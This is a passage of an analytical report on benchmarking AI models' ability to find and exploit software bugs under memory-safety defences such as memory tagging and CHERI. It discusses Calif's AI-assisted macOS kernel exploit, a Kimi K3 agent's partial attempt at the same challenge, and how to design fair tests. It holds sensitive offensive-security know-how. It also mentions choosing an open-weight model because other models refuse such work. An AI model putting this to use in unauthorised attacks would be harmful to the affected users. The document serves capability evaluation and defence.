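The 69 extra successes did not follow the test's instructions, but an attacker would still count them as successes. A model that gives up on one bug and finds an easier one nearby does what attackers do when a defence makes a bug useless. Discarding those runs gives a cleaner measure of exploit building but misses this ability.

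Mythos Preview scored 17% on *ExploitGym*, where the defences were off, and 44% on *ExploitBench*, where they were on. The higher score must come from other differences between the tests, which use different bugs, time limits and numbers of attempts. Lee and Brumley also point out that *ExploitGym* tests each model inside its developer's own tool, and that under its two-hour limit some models took about eight times as many turns as others.

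To measure how much a mitigation hinders a model, a tester has to run the model on the same bugs with the mitigation on and off. *ExploitGym* has switches for this, but Cheng and colleagues report only the baseline, so we don't know how many of their 157 successes would remain with the mitigations on.

An earlier Anthropic test on Firefox 147 has the same limitation. Carlini and colleagues counted 181 working exploits by Mythos Preview and two by Opus 4.6. These were successful attempts, not separate bugs, and they targeted the browser's JavaScript engine in a test setup without Firefox's process sandbox. The difference between the models is large, but it concerns the stage before most of the browser's defences apply.

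### What the benchmarks leave out

*ExploitBench* uses builds of V8 for x64, the 64-bit version of the x86 architecture, and no x86 processor on sale has tagging, PAC or CHERI. *ExploitGym* has no settings for these defences either. The *ExploitGym* baseline and the *ExploitBench* results are therefore evidence about attacks on a typical PC or server today, and only indirectly about attacks on a phone with Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE).

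The V8 sandbox also acts later than tagging, after an attacker has corrupted memory. A model's success in escaping the sandbox therefore doesn't predict how often it would obtain a primitive under tagging.

The grades would also change meaning on a processor with tagging. *ExploitBench* counts a crash in the vulnerable engine as progress, but with synchronous tagging that crash could be the tag check stopping the attack. The top grade requires an exploit to work in all three rounds, which would exclude nearly all exploits that rely on luck. If each round needed one independent guess at a tag, the chance of passing all three would be (1/16)³, or one in 4,096.

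### A root exploit on an M5 Mac

Calif's exploit is better evidence about tagging because it ran on a physical M5 Mac with MIE on in the kernel. The data-only attack combined two vulnerabilities in macOS 26.4.1 and used only normal system calls to get from an ordinary account to root, which has full administrative control.

The work ran from 25 April to 1 May 2026. Bruce Dang found the bugs, Dion Blazakis joined the company two days later, and Josh Maine built the tools. Calif had already been studying how AI could help build exploits that work despite memory tagging.

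According to Calif, Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and assisted throughout the development of the exploit. It found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known classes. MIE was harder for the model to bypass alone because the defence was new, and Calif says its own experts were needed for this step. The account includes no transcripts or record of the hours spent by the model or the experts, so it doesn't show how long the experts would have taken without the model, or how far the model would have got without them.

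Calif delivered its report to Apple in person. Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026), published on 14 May, criticised the *Wall Street Journal*'s coverage that day as heavy on hyperbole and light on technical detail. Apple had just credited Calif, together with Claude and Anthropic's researchers, for a kernel bug that it fixed in macOS 26.5. That bug could be confused with the MIE work, but ironPeak pointed out that it was not part of the MIE exploit.

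Apple fixed both bugs in macOS 26.6. *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) described them publicly on 27 July. Both were in code that connects a Mac to file servers. One made the kernel return memory it had allocated but never filled, so a program could read whatever was left there. The other was a type confusion, in which the kernel treated a number from outside as a pointer.

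This partly answers whether the exploit beat the tag check or avoided it, which Calif's announcement had left open. Reading leftover data from a block of memory that the kernel properly owns doesn't cause a tag mismatch, so tagging doesn't detect it. The type confusion is less clear, because the processor can still check the tag when the kernel follows the resulting pointer, and the July post doesn't explain how the exploit dealt with that check. The team planned to present the whole exploit at the Black Hat conference on 5 August and publish a full report afterwards.

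Blazakis and colleagues call the two bugs especially, though not uniquely, powerful for attacking Apple's kernel. By then Calif had reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple since March. Both facts fit the view that tagging leaves few bugs exploitable.

Before the talk, Calif invited anyone, including AI systems and mixed teams of people and AI, to build their own exploit from the same two bugs. Entrants had to get from an ordinary account to root on a recent Mac with MIE fully on, and Calif asked them not to stop once they could read and write kernel memory. Calif considers attacks on Apple's kernel one of the hardest benchmarks for AI-assisted exploit development.

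The challenge is a narrower test than Calif's work. Entrants received two bugs that Calif had already shown could survive MIE, so they didn't need to find bugs or judge which were worth pursuing. Blazakis and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise is artificial and may not be the easiest way to get root.

### An AI agent that stopped short of root

*Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) describes one attempt at the challenge. Suiche gave the task to an AI agent, a program that lets a model use tools and work through a long job by itself. The agent ran on Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download. The agent wrote the account and Suiche published it, so both were reporting on their own work.

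Suiche's post describes five days of work, although the log runs from 28 July to 5 August and contains 43 hours of activity. The agent first confirmed that it could write to kernel memory after less than seven hours of activity. It then spent about 36 hours checking the write, reading memory and unsuccessfully trying to gain root access.

On three separate boots, it wrote a chosen value and read it back exactly. It also found a limited way to read kernel memory, and on nine boots it worked out where the system had loaded the kernel. Twice it changed a kernel security setting, after which the system became unstable.

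The agent's main obstacle was that each restart moves things around in memory, so it needed the address of at least one of its own records each time. The bug that discloses leftover memory was supposed to provide this address. But the agent's virtual machine was doing little else, so the leaked memory was usually empty. One of the agent's own tools was also overwriting the traces it hoped to find.

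Other defences blocked shortcuts. Apple keeps the records of each user's privileges in protected kernel memory, where the agent's write could not change them, and signs many of the kernel's important pointers with PAC. The agent identified both limits by analysing the kernel and moved on to other ideas.

According to the post, the agent was slow to recognise when a step depended on luck. It kept looking for a systematic cause and took many restarts to accept that it might have to wait for the one start in 20 that worked. The post's claim that the remaining work was tedious and needed no new insight can't be checked, because the agent never finished.

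We can learn little about memory tagging from the attempt. Suiche lists the mitigations that were on, including address randomisation and PAC, but doesn't say whether the virtual machine enforced memory tags. None of the obstacles in the post is a tag mismatch, so either the bugs avoided the tag checks or the virtual machine had none. Calif's exploit ran on a physical Mac with MIE on, so the two results aren't a fair comparison of the models or the teams.

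Suiche also intervened occasionally, telling the agent when it was wasting effort and suggesting that it study the crash logs, though he didn't choose the techniques. This makes the result slightly weaker evidence of what the model can do alone.

The Kimi K3 result is more interesting as a sign of how quickly open-weight models are improving. An earlier version, Kimi K2.6, built no primitive for any of the 41 V8 bugs in the main *ExploitBench* runs. A few months later, Kimi K3 could build one in the kernel of a recent version of macOS. But the bugs and time limits were very different, and a longer attempt with a human reviewer might have helped Kimi K2.6 too.

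Suiche writes that he used Kimi K3 because models from Anthropic and OpenAI refuse such work early on. If so, a low score for one of those models could reflect its training to refuse rather than a lack of skill.

### Is bypassing a defence a separate skill from finding bugs?

*ExploitBench* provides the best evidence that building a primitive inside the V8 sandbox and escaping the sandbox are separate skills. With coaching, GPT-5.5 built primitives from 22 bugs, up from 13, but escaped the sandbox with only one bug, down from two. Gemini 3.1 Pro built primitives from more bugs than GPT-5.5 in the main runs but never escaped.

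Calif's account supports the same conclusion, since the model found familiar kinds of bugs quickly and needed more help with an unfamiliar defence. The Kimi K3 attempt fits that conclusion less well. The agent had the bugs from the start and built working primitives, but an unfavourable memory layout stopped it.

The skills also tend to improve together. Mythos Preview was better than every public model at triggering bugs, building primitives and escaping the sandbox. Better general reasoning could explain all three. If so, a model that finds many more bugs may soon be better at bypassing defences too.

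Finding more bugs can also substitute for bypass skill. Suppose that 2% of the bugs in a kernel happen to survive MIE, that each bug is independent of the others, and that the attacker can recognise the survivors. The chance of having at least one is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

for *n* bugs. That comes to 18% for ten bugs and 87% for 100. The 2% is invented, but it shows why a model that is only good at finding bugs could still help an expert to defeat a strong filter. Calif makes a similar prediction, that AI systems will find enough bugs for some to be strong enough to get past even the best mitigations.

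Stefan Esser, a researcher at Calif, describes something similar in his summary of a forthcoming Black Hat talk, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Exclave Exploitation and the Camera Indicator Lights*. The talk is about Exclaves, the parts of Apple's systems that are isolated even from the kernel. Esser's team used one bug to gain a foothold on older devices, and an AI agent then "kept finding more bugs" until the team could run code on the newest ones. The summary doesn't mention MIE or which model the team used, so it supports the general idea but not a particular claim about tagging.

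iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026) reports that Calif's researchers took full control of an iPhone 18 Pro in October 2026 despite MIE, and that their access survived a restart. A week later they did the same to the new iPhone Duo on its launch day, through the messaging apps Signal and iMessage. Apple fixed most of the flaws in iOS 27.2 on 26 October. Calif has published no technical details, and iTnews doesn't say whether AI helped with these attacks.

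The iPhone Duo result matters because MIE was mainly meant to stop remote attacks on iPhones. The attack came about 13 months after MIE launched. The result doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed against phones in ordinary use, or whether the owner had to do anything for this one to work.

A few cases can show that an exploit is possible, but they can't establish a success rate. Even if the M5 exploit had been the only attempt ever made, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from 2.5% to 100%. Researchers have almost certainly made other attempts without reporting the failures, which makes the rate even harder to estimate. By comparison, 18 successes on 41 bugs give an interval of about 30% to 59%, if those bugs were a fair sample.

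The cases also don't show how much the model contributed and how much the experts did. Measuring that would require giving the same bugs and the same time to experts alone, a model alone, and both together, each with MIE on and off. Calif tested only experts and a model together with MIE on, and its researchers are among the best in the field.

AI can also help an attacker gain root access without having to bypass MIE. In *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*, Sims describes Bynario, a seven-person security firm that reported eight exploits to Apple in 2025 and used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks in 2026. One of them gave root access on macOS through an old login method in the Screen Sharing feature. It didn't corrupt memory, so MIE's tag checks could not stop it.

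## Are language models better at logic bugs than at memory corruption?

As memory defences spread, logic bugs like the one in Screen Sharing will probably account for more of the attacks that still work, but most of the exploit tests described so far use memory bugs. Those tests understate what language models could do to a well-protected system if the models are better at logic bugs, and overstate it if they are worse.

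Finding, proving and exploiting a bug need separate comparisons. On the chat server, proving the password-reset flaw means showing that the owner never meant to allow such resets, but exploiting it takes only one request and a login. Proving the use-after-free takes one input that triggers the bad access, but exploiting it takes every step from arranging memory to getting past the defences.

Language models probably exploit known logic bugs more easily than known memory bugs. They can prove a memory bug more easily than a logic bug, because tools can confirm it. It is still unclear which kind they find more readily, partly because bugs that are easier to prove are also easier to count.

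### Why logic bugs may suit language models

Unlike a fuzzer, a language model can use a program's comments, function names and documentation to infer what the program is meant to do, and compare that with what the code does. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview does this reliably, for example by identifying that a login function should admit only authorised users even when the code contains a way around the check.

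They say the model found many logic bugs in web applications. Some let a stranger become an administrator, or log in without a password or a two-factor code. Others let an attacker delete data remotely. In widely used cryptography libraries, it found mistakes that could let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt traffic. It also found that the Linux kernel deliberately gave ordinary programs a pointer that revealed the kernel's location in memory. An attacker could use that pointer to defeat address randomisation without a bad memory access.

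Outsiders can't yet check most of this. Almost none of the flaws had been fixed when Anthropic published its post, so it released cryptographic hashes of some reports, which will later show that the reports existed at the time. One of the cryptographic flaws, a way around certificate checks, became public on the same day.

Logic bugs also let an attacker skip steps such as finding a kernel address, the step that kept the Kimi K3 agent from getting root. Carlini and colleagues report a similar problem in Linux. Mythos Preview found a number of memory bugs in the kernel, many of which an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layered defences kept it from exploiting them remotely, even after several thousand scans. It succeeded only with exploits that start from an account on the machine, and it often had to chain two to four flaws to build one, whereas Copy Fail needed no chain.

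Language models can also write memory exploits. In another Anthropic test, Mythos Preview chose 40 promising bugs from a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel. It wrote working exploits for more than half of the 40. One exploit took half a day and cost less than $1,000.

### Why memory bugs may suit them better

Without a crash to go by, a model that suspects a logic bug must judge for itself whether the program's behaviour is wrong, and it can easily be mistaken. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk tested how well models find 17 kinds of weakness in JavaScript code. Snyk warned that a model can mistake code that only looks vulnerable for code that an attacker could exploit.

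Some logic bugs also span several parts of a program. According to *Agora* (2026), a paper on finding bugs in the protocols that keep distributed computers in agreement, existing AI bug finders mostly look at local patterns in the code and can't follow behaviour that depends on several components or on earlier events. The paper presents its own system as the remedy, so its authors have a reason to stress the weaknesses of others. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview also suggests that the newest models can do more.

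The share of AI reports that turn out to be correct varies widely. In the preprint *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) cite a confirmed share of about 5% for the reports that curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, received in 2025, and 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings they assessed.

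Tools that test applications have also scored well. A security firm confirmed 96% of the findings of one commercial agent, Aikido Attack. Companies on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne accepted 72% of 886 reports from another, XBOW. This suggests that models can identify real flaws without a crash to confirm them. But XBOW's staff reviewed its reports before sending them, and the share of correct reports doesn't measure how many flaws a tool missed. Lbath and colleagues rate AI systems by task, not by kind of bug, so their figures can't show which kind the models handle better.

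Public records don't settle the question either. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of CVE records more than doubled in 2026 and rose for every class of vulnerability, which would be odd if AI tools found only memory bugs. But fewer than 3% of the records name an AI system as the finder, so nobody knows how much of the rise in each class is due to AI.

### How sanitizers bias the record

Sanitizers are the checking tools that testers compile into a program to catch bad memory accesses. Carlini and colleagues give four reasons for concentrating on memory bugs, roughly in order of importance:

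1. The most critical software is written in C and C++.
2. People have audited this code so often that the remaining bugs are hard to find, which makes them a good test.
3. Sanitizers make memory bugs easy to verify.
4. The team has long experience of exploiting memory corruption.

The third reason matters a lot in practice. When the team sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, the developers confirmed all of them. The team has no comparable check for logic bugs, and its post doesn't give the number of logic bugs or their false-positive rate.

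This can make a model look much better at memory bugs than at logic bugs when it is equally good at both. Suppose a model reports 100 memory bugs and 100 logic bugs, and 60 of each are real. A sanitizer automatically confirms all 60 real memory bugs. The researchers have time to check only 20 of the logic bugs by hand, and 12 of those are real. They announce 60 memory bugs and 12 logic bugs, a ratio of five to one.

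Some tests give no credit for logic bugs. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source programs and grades the worst crash they can cause on a scale of one to five. Mythos Preview reached the top grade, full control over the flow of execution, on ten programs. A missing permission check would score nothing on this scale, however much damage an attacker could do with it.

Sanitizers also help the model while it works. If it suspects that a function mishandles a length, it can try an input and learn within seconds whether it was right. When it tests a suspected permission flaw, it sees what the program does but still has to judge whether the program should do that.

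The same advantage could apply in training, because a developer can reward a crash automatically but would struggle to reward a correct judgement about intent. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills, so there is no direct evidence of this effect in that model.

The advantage comes from the tool rather than the kind of bug. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes how security reviewers used Google's Gemini model to search the C code of Intel TDX, a technology for isolating virtual machines, for both memory and logic bugs. They relied on Gemini's reading of the code rather than on proofs of concept written by the model. Gemini sometimes missed a bounds check on the lines just before an array access, and so reported memory bugs that did not exist.

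The reviewers found that Gemini seldom revised its assessment of a report within a conversation, so they had it assess each report again in a new one. Sorting real reports from false ones remained the bottleneck, and without a sanitizer this was much the same problem for memory bugs as for logic bugs.

Neither a sanitizer report nor a proof of concept settles whether an attacker can use the bug. Carlini's team might have dismissed one FreeBSD flaw by assuming that stack canaries would block an attack, but Mythos Preview's working exploit showed that the canaries did not cover that code.

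### Results from targets without memory corruption

Tests on smart contracts give the clearest scores on logic bugs. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money, and their code is usually public. Their flaws are mostly mistakes in the rules for moving money. In November 2025, for example, an attacker used a rounding error to take more than $120 million from Balancer, an application for trading cryptocurrencies.

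*AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (Xiao, Killian and colleagues, 2025) introduced SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 contracts that people exploited between 2020 and 2025. The model receives the contract's code but no description of the flaw, and has an hour to write an exploit that runs on a simulated blockchain. It succeeds if it ends with at least 0.1 more of the blockchain's own currency than it started with, a threshold that excludes small profits from price differences. Profit therefore shows that the model exploited a logic bug, much as a sanitizer report shows that a memory bug was triggered.

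Ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, with up to eight attempts each. Some models' training data may have included accounts of the older attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of the 20 contracts that attackers hit after its training data ended.

All 12 exploits in Cheng and colleagues' updated version became public after 1 January 2026, too late to be in the training data of any model tested. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, compared with about $20 million for the next-best model. If the 12 were a fair sample, the 95% interval for Mythos Preview's success rate would run from about 74% to 100%.

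The dollar totals don't measure skill well. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount stolen depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and did not rise with any measure of complexity they tried. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the value in the part of their benchmark that postdates the models' training data. The totals do reflect one useful skill, getting the most out of a flaw. GPT-5 took $1.12 million from one contract, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million from the same contract because it also attacked other places where the flaw appeared.

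The researchers also ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both models found the same two previously unknown flaws. In one contract, a function that should only have calculated a user's rewards also credited the user with them. In the other, anyone could claim fees if the token's creator had not named a recipient. An attacker exploited this second flaw four days after the models found it. The models' exploits were worth $3,694 in total, slightly more than the $3,476 it cost to run GPT-5 on every contract. Nobody knows how many other flaws the contracts contained, so the results don't give a success rate.

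Web applications are closer to ordinary software. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 flaws from 25 open-source systems, for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. The flaws fall into nine of the ten categories in a standard list of web application risks. The benchmark has separate tasks for finding a flaw, exploiting a given one and patching a given one.

One of the flaws, in a platform called Lunary, let a user delete another customer's project because the code never checked whether the user had permission. General checks on the server and database would not have caught this. Zhang and colleagues therefore also test each exploit on repaired copies of the system, and count a discovery if the exploit works on the original but fails on at least one repaired copy. This method can automatically confirm exploits of known logic bugs. However, a model that found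 a new flaw would get no credit unless its exploit also disrupted the server or its data.

OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model had the highest detection rate, finding a flaw in 12.5% of the 40 cases, and it exploited 47.5% of the flaws it was told about. The best agent at exploitation succeeded with 67.5%. These scores are old, from models of early 2025. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench*, an online record of the results, lists ten agents, two more than the paper, but has results for only 28% of the combinations of agent and task.

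The table compares these results with those of *ExploitBench*.

| Test | What the model receives | How the test checks success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, 2026 exploits | The contract's code | Money gained in simulation | Mythos Preview, 12 of 12 in up to eight attempts |
| *BountyBench*, finding | Code and a running system | Exploit fails on a repaired copy, or disrupts the system | Codex with o3, 5 of 40 in up to three attempts |
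| *BountyBench*, exploiting | Also the details of the flaw and a way to check the exploit | Exploit works on the original and fails on the repaired copy | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 27 of 40 in up to three attempts |
| *ExploitBench* | Code, a description of the bug and its patch | Exploit runs its own code in three memory layouts | Mythos Preview, 18 of 41 in three attempts |

The exploitation results support the idea that known logic bugs are easier to exploit than known memory-corruption bugs. Models from early 2025 exploited up to 27 of 40 known web flaws, whereas the public models in the main *ExploitBench* runs, many of them about a year newer, never managed to run their own code through any of the 41 V8 bugs. But the goals were very different. In the Lunary task, the model was given a user's login and the identifier of the project to delete, so it had little left to work out. Running code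 in V8 required getting past several defences.

The results for finding bugs conflict. Mythos Preview found and exploited every smart contract flaw without a hint, while the 2025 models found very few flaws in web applications. That could reflect a year of progress, or the fact that a contract is usually far smaller than a web application. The number of attempts matters too. If a model had a one-in-four chance on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success would be

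1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58% in three attempts

1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 90% in eight

so a test that allows eight attempts can make the same model look much stronger.

All of these benchmarks start from bugs that people had already found, and attackers had already used those in SCONE-bench to steal money. The benchmarks leave out bugs that people overlooked, which may be the ones on which models and people differ most. The web benchmark also includes flaws that are not really logic bugs. Carlini and colleagues consider SQL injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as a database command, closer to memory corruption than to a mistake about who may do what.

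### What a fair comparison would look like

A fair test would pair a memory bug with a logic bug from the same program. The Linux kernel would be a good source, since it has both use-after-free flaws and logic bugs related to Copy Fail. Both bugs in a pair should have become public after the model's training cutoff. Injection flaws should form a separate group.

The two bugs should also be equally hard for people. Testers could give skilled researchers the same amount of time on each bug, then pair bugs that took about as long to find and exploit. Bug bounty size is a poor substitute for this measure, because companies pay partly for the damage a flaw could do. The researchers should include specialists in both kinds of bug, since a panel of memory experts would make logic bugs look harder than they are. This step would cost the most, but without it a model might score higher on logic bugs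 only because those bugs were easier.

Hints can matter more than the kind of bug. ZeroDayBench transplants 22 critical flaws into different open-source projects and grades models on fixing them. According to Cyber LLM Benchmark Hub, a website that collects scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 12.8% of the tests without a hint, 32.9% when it knew the category of weakness, and 95.7% with full information. If a comparison gave models the patch for memory bugs but only the category for logic bugs, the difference in hints alone could produce a large gap. Even category names may not help equally, because "use-after-free" is a more precise description of what to look for than "missing authorisation". Testers could check whether hints are equally helpful by measuring how much time each one saves human researchers.

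Logic bugs and memory corruption need the same oracle, and Zhang and colleagues' rule that an exploit must work before the fix and fail after it suits both. Testers should also include repaired code and count how often the model reports a bug that isn't there, so that a model can't score well by reporting everything.

To separate a model's skill from the help it gets from tools, testers could run each search with and without automatic feedback. For memory bugs, the feedback would come from a sanitizer. For logic bugs, testers could write rules such as "no user may delete another user's project" and have the test report any violation. They would need to include many rules that no bug breaks, because a single rule would reveal the flaw.

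| Result on matched bugs | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The model finds, proves and exploits more of the logic bugs, with and without feedback | Models are better at logic bugs |
| The model does better on the memory bugs at all three stages, with and without feedback | Models are better at memory bugs |
| The model finds more memory bugs only when it has a sanitizer | The tools cause the difference |
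| The model finds fewer logic bugs but exploits more of the ones it is given | The answer depends on the stage |

Human researchers should also take the final test on the matched bugs, so testers can check whether the two kinds were equally hard. If people also did better on the logic bugs, only the amount by which the model's advantage on those bugs exceeded theirs would count as evidence for the first row.

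Such a test would have to be larger than most existing benchmarks. If a model's true success rates were 60% on one kind of bug and 40% on the other, testers would need about 95 bugs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.2² ≈ 94

This calculation treats logic bugs and memory-corruption bugs as separate samples, and matching them well could reduce the number needed. Detecting a difference as large as 70% against 30% would take only about 21 of each.

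## How can testers build targets on protected platforms?

Testers can measure a defence by using the same bug twice, once with the defence and once without. In one respect, this is easier than comparing logic bugs fairly with memory bugs, which requires pairs of different bugs that are equally hard.

### One bug, several builds

In a paired design, testers build the program containing a given bug without protection, with memory tagging, for CHERI and, where a faithful port exists, in Rust. The model gets the same bug description, tools and budget each time. The drop in success from the unprotected build to a protected one then depends on how much the defence blocks and how well the model gets around it.

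*ExploitGym* comes closest to this design. Cheng and colleagues gave only its baseline figures, but the benchmark's own paper also reports a second round, in which the researchers re-ran every solved task with standard mitigations enabled, such as address randomisation and the V8 sandbox.

| Model | Ordinary programs, off → on | V8, off → on | Linux kernel, off → on | Total, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
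| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |

Mythos Preview solved about 30% more tasks than GPT-5.5 with mitigations off, and more than twice as many with them on. GPT-5.5 solved more kernel tasks in both settings. Since both models faced the same defences, the difference in their losses is evidence of a difference in skill. The other four models lost all their exploits when mitigations were on.

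Part of each drop may be luck, because the researchers made one attempt per task and re-ran only the tasks a model had already solved. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could build primitives from known kernel bugs. They ran GPT-5.4 five times on the same 25 Linux tasks. It solved between 8 and 13 tasks in each run and 21 at least once. Those 21 tasks produced 51 successes, so each was solved in only about 2.4 of the five runs on average. Re-running only the solved tasks would therefore produce a drop even with nothing changed. Testers can avoid this by running the unprotected and protected builds equally often on every bug.

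Apart from the defence, the builds should also differ as little as possible. The V8 engines in *ExploitBench* are x64 builds, so comparing them with a tagged Arm build would mix the effects of tagging and of changing processors. A better baseline is the same Arm program on the same chip, with the same allocator and tag checks turned off.

CHERI makes this harder because its pointers take up 16 bytes instead of eight. Suppose the chat server's record holds a 16-byte display name, then the status pointer, then a four-byte administrator number. A bug lets an attacker write 12 bytes past the end of the name. On an ordinary processor, those 12 bytes cover the pointer and the administrator number. In the CHERI build they end inside the pointer, so the data-only attack fails just because the record has grown. The tester should lengthen the overflow so that it still covers the administrator number,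 or leave the bug out.

Safe Rust would reject or stop most of the original memory bugs, so a score of zero on those would be no evidence about the model's ability. A Rust port is useful for testing bugs that remain after translation, such as mistakes in unsafe blocks, calls to C libraries or the program's logic. Testers should report how many bugs the port removed separately from how many the model failed to exploit.

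A tester can't tell from a drop in one model's success rate whether the defence was strong or the model was weak. Suppose a model exploits 24 of 40 bugs without tagging and three with it. If specialists given the same time exploit 30 without tagging and 12 with it, then at least 12 bugs remain usable. If the model's three are among those 12, it exploited a quarter of the bugs known to be usable. Without the specialists' results, a tester might have concluded that tagging had made 37 of the 40 bugs useless.

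### Which machines to use

The table compares the available platforms. The entries on cost and scale are judgements based on how each platform works, not measurements.

| Platform | Defence | Cost and scale | Fidelity | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 8 and later phones | MTE | Moderate cost, but each run needs a phone and a reset | Real chips, with known tag leaks on the Pixel 8 | Local attacks, including timing leaks |
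| Apple devices with A19 or M5 chips | MIE and PAC | Higher cost, and Apple controls the software | The same protection that customers have | Complete attacks on phones and Macs |
| AmpereOne servers | MTE | Expensive machines, but each can run many tests at once | Real chips, without phone software | Large sets of Linux and V8 bugs |
| Morello boards | CHERI | Research boards in limited supply | A real chip, but not one in any product | CHERI with a full operating system |
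| CHERIoT boards | CHERI for microcontrollers | Small boards, with chips only starting to reach the market | Real chips, but too small for a browser or Linux | Embedded devices |
| QEMU and similar emulators | MTE or CHERI instructions | Very cheap, with as many copies as the tester's computers can run | Correct instructions, but no realistic timing | Development, and steps that don't depend on timing |

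An Arm server with MTE is probably the best starting point for a large test because most existing benchmarks already run on Linux, though porting them still takes work. Lee and Brumley package each V8 bug in an image of about 80 GB, so one set of builds for their 41 bugs takes up about 3.3 TB. Their check for control of the program also reads a register that exists only on x64, so an Arm version would need a new check.

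Testers also have to confirm that the defence is on. Suiche doesn't report whether the Kimi K3 agent's virtual machine enforced memory tags, so the result is hard to interpret. Testers could begin each run by deliberately accessing memory with the wrong tag, and discard the run if the processor doesn't fault. On Android, they would also have to choose the setting that halts the kernel on a tag fault.

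On Apple's newest devices, testers can't get the unprotected build by switching off MIE in the kernel. They could instead run the same version of macOS on an older Mac, which has the type-separating allocators but not EMTE, though the two chips differ in other ways. Morello is more convenient because the same board can run both ordinary Arm programs and CHERI ones.

Phones are the most awkward targets to use in large numbers. *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark from the AI security company Irregular, tests models on physical phones and other systems. Irregular had to build device racks, a way to reset each phone to the same state, and controls on the phones' network access.

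### Why an emulator can't test a timing leak

QEMU translates each instruction into instructions for the computer it runs on and reproduces its result. It can correctly compare two tags and raise a fault when they differ, which is enough to test whether a model picks a bug that never causes a mismatch.

The attacks in *TikTag* and *Sticky Tags* leak tags through traces left in the cache by instructions that the processor runs speculatively and then discards. QEMU doesn't model this speculative execution or the Pixel 8's cache, so even a highly skilled AI model would fail to leak a tag this way in QEMU. The tester would then wrongly conclude that tags stay secret on the Pixel 8.

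Emulators also distort attacks that have to finish quickly. Brand's crash-handler attack on asynchronous tagging needed about 0.076 milliseconds, and a timer that fired every 4 milliseconds would have caught it about 2% of the time. If an emulator ran the program 20 times slower while the timer kept real time, the timer would catch the attack far more often:

0.076 × 20 / 4 = 0.38

The same exploit would fail 38% of the time, and the tester might wrongly blame the model or praise the defence.

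Simulators that model a processor's internals are more realistic. *TechReport* (2026) presents gem5-CHERI and describes it as the first such simulator for CHERI. It is meant for exploring processor designs, and support for several cores is left to future work. Testers could use it to look for timing leaks in a modelled CHERI core, but not for races between cores, and a leak in the simulator might not exist in any real chip. These simulators also run far slower than hardware, so an AI model couldn't make the many attempts that exploit development usually takes.

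For most purposes, testers can develop a task in an emulator and use real hardware for the scored runs. They should report any emulator scores separately and leave out any step that depends on timing.

### What should count as success?

On a tagged machine, a better sign of success than a crash is that the attacker has obtained a random secret it has no permission to read, as in *ExploitGym*. A crash is a poor sign because it usually means the defence worked.

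Jang and colleagues apply the same idea to single steps of an exploit. To test whether a model can read and write the kernel's heap, they plant blocks there containing random values that change every time the virtual machine starts. For their Windows tasks, the model must write a random value to a random address, and a second virtual machine inspects the first. That setup would suit a kernel that halts on a tag fault, since a checker inside the same machine would stop with it. Their Linux checkers gave the correct result in all 108 test cases, which included deliberate attempts to cheat.

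Some of these checks would lose their meaning on protected platforms. Lee and Brumley test whether an exploit can read any address by placing a secret on a new page and giving the exploit the page's address. An exploit would always fail this test on CHERI, because a plain number can't serve as a pointer. A fairer check would put the secret in another user's record, which some valid pointer in the program already reaches. Finding the kernel's location, one of the Linux tasks that Jang and colleagues set, would gain an attacker almost nothing on CHERI, because an address alone gives no access.

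For tagging, testers could add a check on whether the model has learned a tag by asking it for the tags of five new allocations. Even if the allocator left only eight choices each time, the chance of guessing all five would be 1 in 8⁵, or 1 in 32,768.

A test should also accept data-only attacks. *ExploitGym* counts only unauthorised code execution and acknowledges that this leaves out other serious outcomes. A tester could check from outside whether the attacker's process has gained administrator rights, or put the secret in a file that only an administrator may read and accept any method of reading it. Tests for logic bugs would also need written rules, such as "no user may read another user's messages", because an attacker may be able to break such a rule without any special privilege.

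Recovering a secret doesn't show which bug the model used, and testers need to know that when they compare the same bug across builds. *ExploitGym* uses AI judges to determine this. On 58 exploits that two people had labelled, one judge agreed with them on all 58 and the other on 56. In later use, the two judges agreed on 294 of 313 tasks, and people settled the rest. Testers should also report successes that used other bugs.

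Recognising that a bug can't be exploited is also a skill. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early in *ExploitGym* because they judged the bug unexploitable. To score that judgement, testers could give a model ten bugs, three of which experts had exploited with memory tagging enabled, and ask it to choose which ones to work on.

### What should a crash cost?

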